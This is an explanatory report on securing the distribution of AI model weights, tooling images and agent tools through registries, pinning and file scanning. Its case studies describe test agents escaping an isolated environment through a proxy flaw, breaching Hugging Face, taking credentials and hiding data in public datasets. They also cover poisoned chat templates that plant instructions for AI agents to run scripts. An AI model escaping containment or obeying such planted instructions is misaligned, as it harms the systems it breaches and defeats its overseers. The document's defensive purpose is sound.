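# Controlling the distribution of model weights and AI tooling images through registries and approval

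## What is distributed, and what copying changes

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) move several kinds of files between people and machines: trained models, the software for training those models further, and the programs that let a model act on other systems. Many organisations restrict this traffic by keeping an internal store of approved files, scanning whatever comes in, recording who approved it and for what use, and limiting which outsiders may obtain models they consider valuable or dangerous. Most of these methods come from ordinary software distribution. They suit AI models imperfectly because a trained model works wherever someone copies it, provided there are computers to run it. An organisation that restricts the supply of new copies still has no control over the copies other people already have.

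### Weights, fine-tuning images and agent tools

An "artifact" is any file or bundle that someone distributes. The most consequential artifact here is a model's weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that represent what a model knows. Weights are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

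Using finished weights takes far less than training them. RAND lists only two further requirements: compute (processing power) for inference, which means running the finished model to produce output, and the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. The architecture offers the owner little protection because it is much less information than the weights, more employees need to know it, an engineer can memorize it and leave with it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

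Container images are the usual way to distribute the software around a model. A container image is a packaged file system that holds a program and everything it needs to run. ORAS, a project that makes tools for storing files in registries, lists these contents as code, runtime, system tools, system libraries and settings. A fine-tuning image contains the software for training an existing model further, typically a deep-learning library, code that drives the graphics processors (GPUs) and some training scripts. Fine-tuning can teach a model a legal or medical specialism, but it can also remove safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of compute.

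Agent tools are newer. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, and an agent tool is software that the agent can call or load to act, for instance to query a database or run a command. Some are MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Others are plug-ins, or "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy AI service and captured the instructions of an attacking agent. These came with about 74 tool definitions for scanning the internet, exploiting web frameworks, copying exposed databases and running a botnet. The agent acted through these tools, and the attackers could use any capable model within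 reach for the planning.

### Registries, tags and digests

A registry stores artifacts, names their versions and enforces rules about who may download or publish them. Hugging Face, where developers publish most open models, is a public hub, a registry open to everyone. Many companies also run private registries for their staff. According to API Evangelist's *OCI Distribution Specification*, the common standard for container registries covers publishing an artifact, downloading it, listing its versions and finding other items in the registry that refer to it, such as a signature. Engineers wrote the standard for container images, but it turned container registries into general-purpose storage, so one registry can now also hold weights and tools.

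One of the two ways to request an artifact from a registry is by its tag, a readable name such as "trainer, version 2.1". Tags are convenient, but ORAS's *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard* warns that the same tag can point to different content over time. Suppose a security team examines version 2.1 on Monday and the publisher uploads a corrected build under the same tag on Tuesday. Anyone who downloads by tag on Wednesday gets a build that the team never examined.

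A digest removes that ambiguity. It is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the exact bytes of a file by a standard procedure. The Open Container Initiative, the industry body behind the standard, requires the hash to be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same value. A person who has received the digest through a trusted channel can therefore fetch the file from an untrusted one, recompute the digest and compare. A match proves that the file is the expected one, but it is no evidence that the file is safe, since malicious software has a digest too. A digest also does not help to recognise altered copies, because changing one byte, compressing the model or training it for a few minutes produces a file with a different digest and much the same abilities.

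### Intake control and release control

Registries and approval serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is intake control, which means deciding which artifacts may enter an organisation and run there. It protects the organisation from harmful artifacts, such as a model file with hidden malicious code or a tool that leaks documents. The flaw may also lie in the model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of AI risks, notes that developers who build a downloaded model into their own systems inherit its weaknesses, including vulnerability to inputs that attackers craft to make it misbehave.

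Release control means deciding who outside the organization may obtain an artifact, either to protect other people from what a recipient might do or to protect the developer's investment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges the choices on a scale that starts with no outside access. The next levels are access through a single application, access through an API (an interface through which other programs send requests), and access through an API that also permits fine-tuning. At all these levels, the weights stay on machines under the developer's control. At the more open levels, users download the weights, sometimes with the training code and data, and sometimes under a licence that restricts use. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. Between API access and public download, a developer can also give the weights to a few chosen outsiders, which raises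 many of the same problems as publication, on a smaller scale.

A hospital that installs an open-weight model practises only intake control, because the developer settled the question of release when it published the files. Copying affects the two kinds of control differently. A bank that refuses a booby-trapped model protects its own machines from that model, however many copies circulate elsewhere. But a single copy held by someone willing to pass it on can undo a developer's effort to withhold a dangerous model. RAND concludes that spending on security for particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A bank would still have good reason to check the copy it runs.

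### How large a set of weights is

The size of a weights file follows from simple arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The parameters are the individual numbers, and the space each one takes up depends on the precision with which the developer stores it. A byte is eight bits, so a parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits, and half a byte at 4 bits. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore occupies 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes (GB), at 16 bits. At 4 bits it occupies 35 GB, which fits on an ordinary 64 GB memory stick. Larger models fit on larger sticks, as *International AI Safety Report* (2025) showed with Llama-3.1-405B, one of the most capable open models of its day. Its 405 billion parameters occupy 810 GB at 16 bits and about 203 GB at 4 bits.

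Quantization reduces the number of bits per parameter. It discards some precision, and the loss in quality varies with the model and the method, but the saving in space is dependable. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) stores the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces its size on disk by about 75%, as the formula predicts.

Real files are somewhat larger than the estimate, partly because quantized files also store scaling factors and developers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision, according to Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator*. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights, which gives 1.4 terabytes (TB) by the formula, but iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* puts the full model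 at about 1.56 TB. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, 104 billion, for each token (a word or piece of a word). That number indicates how much calculation a token takes, but the file must still contain all 2.8 trillion parameters.

RAND expects the size of terabyte-scale weights to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, though only while the weights remain on a network that somebody is watching.

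### What a copy changes

Controls on physical goods depend on tracking stock. Whoever sells or passes on a drum of a restricted chemical no longer has it, so an inspector can compare purchases, use and remaining stock, and a recall brings back the drum itself. Model weights can't be tracked this way because both parties have the model after a transfer. The recipient can make a hundred more copies without using anything up, and returning the file or swearing to have deleted it doesn't prove that no other copies remain. A registry's download log counts only the copies downloaded from that registry, so it is a poor guide to how many exist a month later.

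Commercial software often contacts a licence server, which the vendor runs to confirm that the customer has the right to use the program. Weights contain no program that could make such a check, only numbers, and whoever holds them chooses the software that runs them. A copy also needs no updates or continuing relationship with a supplier. Newer models overtake it and its knowledge becomes outdated, but years later it can still do whatever it could do on the day it was copied. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

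A company that hosts a model on its own machines can, as Toh and Jain list, monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It loses all of these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) had already drawn this contrast, though it said that closed developers can cut off malicious users "in theory". That qualification is sensible, since the power to block people is of little use to a company that fails to notice them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that what the developer does before release matters more because users can modify, host and redistribute the weights out of the developer's sight.

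Some influence over a model remains after its weights have been copied. A licence can forbid certain uses, as Meta's does for Llama, and a court can enforce it against an identifiable company. Hubs can take down files, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but can't make people install it. These measures work on people who are identifiable, careless or cooperative, but the file runs the same for everyone else.

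### How far hardware limits a holder

Someone who has a copy of the weights still needs a machine to run them, and running a model takes more memory than storing it. Lenovo Press's rule of thumb is to add a fifth to the file size, which gives 168 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. A single data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory cannot hold that, but it can hold the 4-bit version. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* calculates that the 35 GB of weights leave 45 GB free for working memory, enough for about 280 simultaneous requests of roughly 4,000 tokens each. Fine-tuning takes considerably more memory than storing or running the model.

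The biggest models seem hard to run, though less so than their file sizes suggest. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors, who can afford the expertise needed to serve and fine-tune these models. The Dell catalogue also suggests a high barrier, since it pairs Moonshot AI's K3 with a server built around NVIDIA's B300 processors. But Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model with 748.5 billion parameters, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. The compressed file took up 338 GiB on the laptop's internal drive (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB), or slightly under 4 bits per parameter. Only about 7.6 GiB of weights stayed in memory, and the program read the rest from the drive as needed for each token.

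The laptop generated only 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second. One English answer of 69 tokens took 65 seconds to begin and more than five minutes to finish, and the first token after a 3,764-token prompt took 309 seconds. Li also had no measure of how much the compression had reduced the model's quality. Generation this slow could not support a business or an agent that works through thousands of steps, but a patient person with a few questions could manage. On this evidence, hardware limits how fast and how widely a holder can use a model more than it limits who can use one at all.

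Smaller models run without long waits. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautioned that small models often do better on benchmarks than in practice. People also steal compute. The attackers in Symantec's study didn't need their own GPU because they looked for other people's unprotected model servers and left the owners to pay.

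### The three kinds of artifact compared

Weights are the extreme case, and rules written for them may suit the other artifacts poorly. It helps to compare artifacts by what a copy needs to stay useful and who controls those things.

| Artifact | What a copy needs in order to stay useful | Where control can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only compute, with software that implements the architecture | Before the first copy leaves; afterwards at the hardware, and by legal action against known holders |
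| Fine-tuning image | Compute, a model to train, and rebuilding as libraries, GPUs and model designs change | On the organisation's own machines; hardly at all over outsiders, who can build an equivalent from public packages |
| Agent tool | Often valid credentials and a live service at the other end | At the service, whose operator can revoke credentials, close accounts or switch it off |

A fine-tuning image is a snapshot of software that keeps changing. Its libraries accumulate known security holes, and a model released next year may use components that this year's libraries do not implement. Li, for example, had to write new code for the attention mechanism, lookup tables and several other parts of DeepSeek's model before its weights would run on his laptop. An old image therefore becomes less useful in a way that old weights do not. This does little to keep fine-tuning out of the wrong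 hands, because most of the ingredients are free to download and a competent engineer can assemble a new image. Restricting these images is useful mainly for controlling which training software is used on an organisation's models and data.

Agent tools are the easiest to control after release. A copied tool that reads a company's customer records is useless once the company cancels the key to the database, however widely the code has spread. But tools that work entirely on the user's own machine, such as a skill made up of written instructions and a script, are nearly as hard to recall as weights. Control through keys also depends on how well people guard them. Providers of hosted models already ban abusive accounts, but the attackers Help Net Security describes evaded the bans by sending requests through strangers' servers and using stolen keys. A stolen key keeps working until its owner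 notices the theft and revokes it.

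## Making an internal registry the only way in

A data scientist can usually download a model from a public hub with one line of code, without anyone else in the organisation knowing. Intake control therefore starts with blocking these direct downloads and providing an internal registry instead, where the organisation can examine a file before anyone runs it.

### From the public hub to the approved store

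*Securely Introducing Open Source Models into Your Organization* (Pearcy, 2025), written for the security company HiddenLayer, recommends blocking Hugging Face's API across the whole organization so that staff have to request models through a form. The block needs to be on the network, because a written policy stops only the people who follow it. It also has to cover more than one address, because hubs often serve large files from separate storage domains and many popular models are also available on Kaggle, GitHub or the Chinese hub ModelScope.

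Requests then go through a proxy repository, a part of the internal registry that fetches files from a public hub on the user's behalf and keeps a copy. Developers change the download address in their tools, and the rest of their code works as before. The proxy fetches a model the first time someone requests it, and later users get the stored copy, even if the hub is down or the publisher has deleted the original. But unless someone configures the proxy to refuse some requests, it passes on whatever people ask for, so the organisation has a record of what came in without any control over it.

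New items stay in quarantine, a repository that ordinary users cannot read, until a decision is made on whether to approve them. Scanners check them for malicious contents and, where the policy requires it, a person reviews the licence and intended use. In Pearcy's version, the request form starts the scan automatically. Models that pass go to an approved store, and those that fail go to a person for review. Pearcy promises that this process, which uses a scanner made by HiddenLayer, can "eliminate" the risk, but no scanner can do that.

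Promotion copies an item from quarantine to the approved repository. The registry should copy the same bytes that the scanners examined and confirm that the digest has not changed, because fetching the model from the hub again might return different files. After promotion, the registry logs every pull (each download by a person or machine) with the account, the time and the digest. If someone later finds malware in an approved model, the security team can use the log to find the machines that received it.

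These steps offer little protection if one person can carry a model through all of them alone. A sensible division of rights looks like this:

| Repository | Who may add files | Who may download |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The proxy's own service account, from listed hubs only | The automated intake process |
| Quarantine | The automated intake process | Scanners and reviewers |
| Approved | A promotion job, after a reviewer other than the requester has agreed | Staff and production machines |
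| Models made in-house | The training systems of named teams | People and machines on that project |

Few people should be able to overwrite or delete a version in the approved repository, and most organisations can forbid overwriting altogether. Otherwise, anyone who can publish there can change what users download under an approved name.

A registry that handles all incoming software is also an attractive target. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment. According to the company's account in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the only network access was for installing packages through an internally hosted proxy and cache. The models found previously unknown flaws in that software, a self-hosted copy of JFrog's Artifactory, and used them to reach the open internet. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) adds that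 the agents used a leftover upload credential to share information with each other. JFrog released a fix, but customers who host Artifactory themselves had to install it. A company that relies on a proxy should patch it quickly, give the machines behind it read-only access, and let the proxy connect only to the hubs it needs.

### Names that lead to the wrong files

Hugging Face identifies a model by the author's account and the model's name, as in "openai/privacy-filter". Each model is a Git repository, so it keeps a history of its versions, called commits. Code that gives only the name gets the latest version, and a publisher can move a named branch or tag to new files, as with a container image's tag.

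An account can also use a company's name without belonging to that company. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes "namesquatting", in which someone registers an account on the hub with a name that resembles or matches a known company's. Attackers had already done this on the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages. In a case recorded as *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a researcher registered an account in a company's name, and the company's own employees found it, assumed it was official and joined.

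A name that was once genuine can be even more dangerous. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. If an author simply deletes an account, users notice because downloads of its models fail, but they get no such warning if the models were first transferred to another account. Suppose a company buys a smaller one, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so existing code continues to work and nobody has a reason to update it. If an attacker then registers the old account name and uploads a model under its old name, the redirect stops working and the same code downloads the attacker's model without any error.

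Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy models straight from Hugging Face and put a green tick beside those that Google had verified as deployable. Several of these models came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model with a hidden program that opened a remote command line. The tick stayed beside the model's name although the files had changed. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the container running it. The attack also worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the same permissions as the customer's deployment. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer existed, and it now blocks their deployment.

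Kaggle, another Google service, also listed models with reclaimable names. Catalogues that copy from Hugging Face can pass hijacked models on to their own users, so a company could receive one without contacting Hugging Face itself. An internal registry that refreshes its copies by name would carry the same risk.

The remedy is to pin the exact version at intake. Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific commit and, for sensitive uses, scanning the repository, then copying it to controlled storage. A commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the files and their history, so an attacker who takes over an abandoned name cannot feasibly put different files under the old identifier. A request for the pinned commit either fails or returns the original files. Some models also load code or other components from a second repository, which needs its own pin.

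Requesting a commit still relies on the hub to return the right files. To guard against a compromised hub, the organisation has to compute the digests itself when the files first arrive and check later copies against them. Pinning also keeps out corrections, so someone has to review each new version to decide whether to adopt it.

### The false Privacy Filter

Pinning does not protect someone who picks the wrong repository. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, HiddenLayer identified malicious code in a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Its description copied the real model's almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but the instructions differed in one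 place, telling users to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script printed fake training output while it downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and ten had other kinds of names. The download count therefore does not show how many victims there were, and HiddenLayer did not estimate the number.

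Popularity is weak evidence because it is easy to fake. A download counter records requests, and a program can send those repeatedly. A high enough count puts the repository on the trending list, where some real users will take its position as a recommendation. An approver would do better to confirm the publisher's account by a separate route, such as a link from the developer's own website, and to ask why a model needs users to run a script at all.

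The case also shows a limit of digests. The script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what it did while every file in the repository still matched its pinned digest. Pinning fixes an artifact's behaviour only if the artifact does not fetch further instructions when it runs. This is a good reason to cut off internet access from the machines that run newly admitted software.

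Some organisations hold every new item for a fixed number of days, hoping that someone else will find any problem first. A three-day hold would probably have outlasted the false Privacy Filter. But a one-week hold would have let through six repositories that HiddenLayer found under another account. They had a nearly identical script and were all uploaded on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer's report.

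### When the hub itself is breached

An organisation that chooses its publishers carefully still depends on the hub that stores their files. The agents that escaped through OpenAI's package proxy in July 2026 then attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the solutions to their test. They used a malicious dataset to exploit flaws in how Hugging Face's servers automatically processed uploads, which let them run their own code on a production machine. From there, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of servers) over a weekend.

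*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the intruding agents accessed, among other things, an internal database, service credentials, production clusters and a small set of source-code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still obtained one secrets file containing 136 keys. They also gained permission to write to source code. The only customer content Hugging Face identified as accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test.

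After the agents' intrusion, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications it hosts for users), and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. After the company released a technical timeline on 27 July, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reported that these images and packages matched their expected digests. The review also found no unauthorised changes to the source code, despite the agents' write access.

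The finding about images and packages is stronger than the one about models, because Hugging Face makes its own packages and had known digests to compare them with. Other people upload the models, and for those the company reported only that it had found no sign of tampering. noze also pointed out that the timeline was the victim's own account and that no independent forensic analysis had yet confirmed it. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. The hosted models were probably untouched, but a company that had recorded digests before July could check by downloading its models again and comparing the digests.

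A quarantine opens files from strangers, as Hugging Face's dataset service did, and its scanner can have flaws, which a malicious file could exploit. According to noze, Hugging Face restricted the remote addresses from which a dataset could load files but not the local paths, so a dataset could point at the server's own files and extract its secrets. Machines that examine untrusted artifacts should hold no valuable credentials and have no route to production systems.

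The agents also used the hub's public features, hiding data in public datasets for other parts of the operation to collect and relaying outgoing traffic through a public Space. If a company lets its machines connect freely to a hub, data can therefore leave through it as well as enter, and blocking direct access closes both routes.

### Downloads that go around the registry

People bypass a registry for ordinary reasons, such as a review that takes a week or a model that came out that morning. Typically, an employee uses a personal hub account to download the model to a laptop at home, copies it to the company's object storage (cloud storage for large files) and sends colleagues the location. By then the model looks like any other internal file. The employees who joined the researcher's false company account did something similar by using a public hub in their employer's name through an account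 their employer did not control.

Other bypasses are probably accidental. Many programs download a model by name the first time they run, and an engineer who installs such a program may not know that it does. Saraf and Balassiano searched open-source projects on GitHub and found thousands that referred to models with reclaimable author names, some in default settings that a user would never look at.

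Their count covers only exposed code. There seems to be no good public measurement of how many employees fetch models without permission. Surveys of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without an employer's approval, mostly cover chatbots, so an organisation that wants a figure has to produce its own.

Network logs are the obvious place to start, because they record connections to known hubs, including blocked attempts, and can reveal very large downloads from unfamiliar addresses. Repeated blocked attempts by one team may mean that the approved route is too slow for its work. Searching the organisation's code for commands that load a model by name finds code that bypasses the registry by accident, provided the search covers default values, comments and example notebooks, as Saraf and Balassiano advise.

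Finding files that have already arrived requires a different search. Weights are easy to spot on managed laptops and in object storage because they are very large and usually come in a few recognisable formats, and the common download tools keep their copies in a standard folder. The security team can compute each file's digest and check it against the list of approved ones. An altered copy would evade a list of banned digests, but this check flags it as an unknown file that the team can investigate. None of these searches can detect a model on an employee's own computer at home until someone brings the file or its output to work.

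## Scanning model files

Opening a quarantined model can run code, even though the model looks like inert data. Some model formats store instructions that the computer runs while loading the file, and some repositories include Python code that has to run before the model will work. A scan looks for such code and tries to separate what the model needs to load from what an attacker has added.

### How loading a model can run code

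In memory, a trained model is a collection of Python objects, such as layers and tables of weights. Saving the model converts those objects to bytes, and loading it rebuilds them. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle, and a pickle file is a small program. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an interpreter inside Python runs the file's instructions one at a time. Some instructions create simple values. Others import a function by name from any Python library on the computer, or call that function with arguments stored in the file.

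Developers like pickle because it can save almost any object. But a pickle file can also name the function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command for it. As soon as someone loads the file, the command runs with that person's permissions. The weights in the same file may still work perfectly, so the user may notice nothing.

Two newer formats, safetensors and GGUF, have no instruction for calling a function. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, holds only the weights and a header that describes them. GGUF followed in August 2023 and is popular for running language models on ordinary computers. Pickle is still in use. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July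 2025 and June 2026. The later count excludes older repositories, many of which people still download, so it shows that new models use pickle less but not that the old files are gone. The publishers in that count include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Loading a model from a repository can also run code without pickle. Model-loading libraries include code for common architectures, but a publisher with an unusual one can put Python files in the repository and name them in its configuration file. The library then imports those files to build the model. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to do this only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets the publisher's code run whatever format the weights are in.

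### What safetensors leaves in place

Choosing safetensors removes the instructions from the weights file but does not affect the other files in the repository. Kellas and colleagues note that publishers who convert a model often keep the old pickle version in the same repository, and that people who fine-tune a model sometimes add a pickle file recording their training settings. An organisation that approves the whole repository also approves those files. It is safer to copy only the files the model needs into the approved store.

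The chat template also remains. This short script arranges the user's messages and any standing instructions into the layout the model learned in training. A safetensors repository keeps it in a separate text file, while GGUF stores it inside the model file, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* reports that nearly all GGUF models include a chat template.

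Most software runs the template in a restricted environment where it cannot access the rest of the computer. JFrog knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF file could run code through its template, and it requires a version of the llama-cpp-python library older than 0.2.72. But a template can still do harm inside the restricted environment because it controls what text the model reads. Someone who edits it can add instructions that the user never sees.

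### Finding the pickle and listing its imports

A scanner first identifies each file's format, and the file name is a poor guide. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 files whose names suggested pickle but for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, and 580 did not need pickle at all. Mistaking a pickle for a harmless format is more dangerous than the reverse, because the scanner will not inspect its contents. Machine-learning libraries often wrap pickle data in a ZIP or other archive, so the scanner has to unpack the file and find everything the loading software would find.

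A scanner reads the pickle instructions without carrying them out and lists the functions and classes they would import. For many models this list is short. Kellas and colleagues studied models made with 16 libraries, and models from 12 of them used only three to five different imports. Models made with YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library, used 63.

Next the scanner compares the list with a policy. A deny-list blocks functions known to be dangerous and lets everything else through, including dangerous functions that nobody has thought of. An allow-list permits only functions known to be safe, so it also blocks harmless ones that nobody has listed.

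A loader can also enforce an allow-list when it opens a model file. The "weights-only" loader in PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has been the default since version 2.6. It blocks any import that isn't on its list, so it prevents forbidden calls that a scanner can only predict.

### How often scanners are wrong

Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models in 2025. Qin and colleagues used a set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models for their 2026 test. They took about a third of their set from the earlier one, so the two tests are not fully independent.

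| Tool | How it decides | Test | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Deny-list | 2025 | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelScan | Deny-list | 2026 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for listed system calls | 2025 | 47.6% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 2026 | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Allow-list | 2026 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
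| PyTorch weights-only loader | Allow-list, enforced during loading | 2025 | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Separate allow-list for each library, enforced during loading | 2025 | 0% | 20.2% |
| DITTO | A language model judges how the file uses its imports | 2026 | 0% | 0.7% |

ModelScan missed nine malicious models in the 2025 test. Five used functions not on its deny-list, three fetched further harmful content only while loading, and the scanner stopped reading the other one too early. A longer deny-list would help with the first five, but attackers could still find other unlisted functions.

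The allow-lists missed almost nothing but refused many harmless models. Fickling's default list permits only a few basic Python types, so it flagged nearly every real model. PyTorch's list permits far more but still blocked every YOLO model in the 2025 test. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% had at least one file the PyTorch loader would refuse. Some developers respond by turning the protection off. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, disabled it in their loading function because their models would not load otherwise.

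PickleBall is designed to keep the allow-list while reducing the refusals. It analyzes a library's source code, identifies which classes and functions that library's models need, and permits only those. The analysis takes a median of 14 seconds per library. Of its 51 wrong refusals, 44 were of YOLO models, partly because those models use inconsistent names for the same components.

DITTO is based on the observation that the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. It follows the pickle instructions without running the risky ones, keeps the steps that involve unfamiliar imports, and passes them to a language model, which judges whether they look like ordinary model-building. The results depend heavily on the language model used. DITTO missed none of the 92 malicious files with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but missed 24 with GPT-4.1-nano. An attacker could also write text into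 the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues describe one such attempt, which failed, but that is little evidence that DITTO would resist others.

The miss rates in the 2026 test are too low because they cover only files that the scanner managed to analyse. All three older scanners failed to analyse the same seven malicious files. If a company lets unreadable files through, PickleScan's miss rate on that test rises from zero to at least 7.6%. An intake system should therefore treat "could not scan" as a failure and send the file to a person.

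Most of the zeros also come from attacks defenders already knew about. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports a new kind of attack that evaded scanners 63% of the time and also got past PyTorch's weights-only loader.

False alarms matter because malicious models are rare. Hugging Face runs PickleScan on uploaded files, and Qin and colleagues looked at its results for 8,859 recent pickle files in popular repositories. It had labelled 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution", together about a third of the files. A reviewer who sees that many warnings will soon stop reading them. Qin and colleagues examined the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used a general-purpose Python function to look up their own parts. Hugging Face may have removed real malware before the count, so this does not show that the label is always wrong.

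An organisation can avoid this judgement for most files by asking for safetensors first and accepting a pickle only if no other version exists. It can then load the pickle with PyTorch's restricted loader on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and approve only the new file. The loader will reject a small number of models, and a person can check their imports against the library that made them.

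### Configuration, templates and trailing data

None of the pickle scanners above would detect a harmful chat template in a GGUF file. In November 2026 the security research group malspark searched all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the group found five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

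One account had attached a Windows program to the end of two model files. The models still worked normally because a GGUF file lists where each block of weights begins and how long it is, and software that runs the model never reads past the last block. The templates were clean at first, but on 26 November, four days after creating the repositories, the account replaced them with versions that instructed the model to begin every reply with a command. A user who copied that command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, would extract the hidden program and start it. The program stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes and took pictures through the webcam.

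The other account's three files contained no program. When a user's message included a common phrase, their template inserted a false system instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The researchers could not recover the script. Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag either account's files.

The models had been downloaded 2,807 times by the time Hugging Face had removed all five repositories on 29 November, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃's report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01. The number of victims is probably well below that, because nobody became infected just by downloading or chatting with the models. Copies downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the instruction that triggered it.

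Five in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but the search covered templates and hidden data and could not rule out other kinds of attack. An earlier check of more than 116,000 GGUF models, listed by Ecosyste.ms, found only one dangerous template, which was a researcher's published exploit, and about 70 that looked suspicious.

A scanner can check for trailing data simply by adding the length of the last block of weights to its starting position and comparing the result with the file size, allowing for a little padding. Safetensors does not permit extra data at the end of the file.

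Checking templates takes more judgement, because many legitimate ones contain conditions and loops. A scanner can compare a template with the one the original developer published and send any difference to a reviewer. It must read the template from the downloaded file, since Pillar Security (2025) found that an attacker could make Hugging Face's website display a clean template while the file contained a different one. Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, did not regard this as a flaw in their platforms and left the checking to users. An organisation can avoid the problem by supplying its own reviewed template when it starts the model, which most software for running GGUF files allows.

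Configuration files deserve the same attention. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account uploaded a fake model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", in a case that JFrog published that month. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the model's configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, which collected passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded the files and sent them to a Hugging Face repository. The same code was in two pickle files. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built the model, because the uploader tested the code on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published its own keys.

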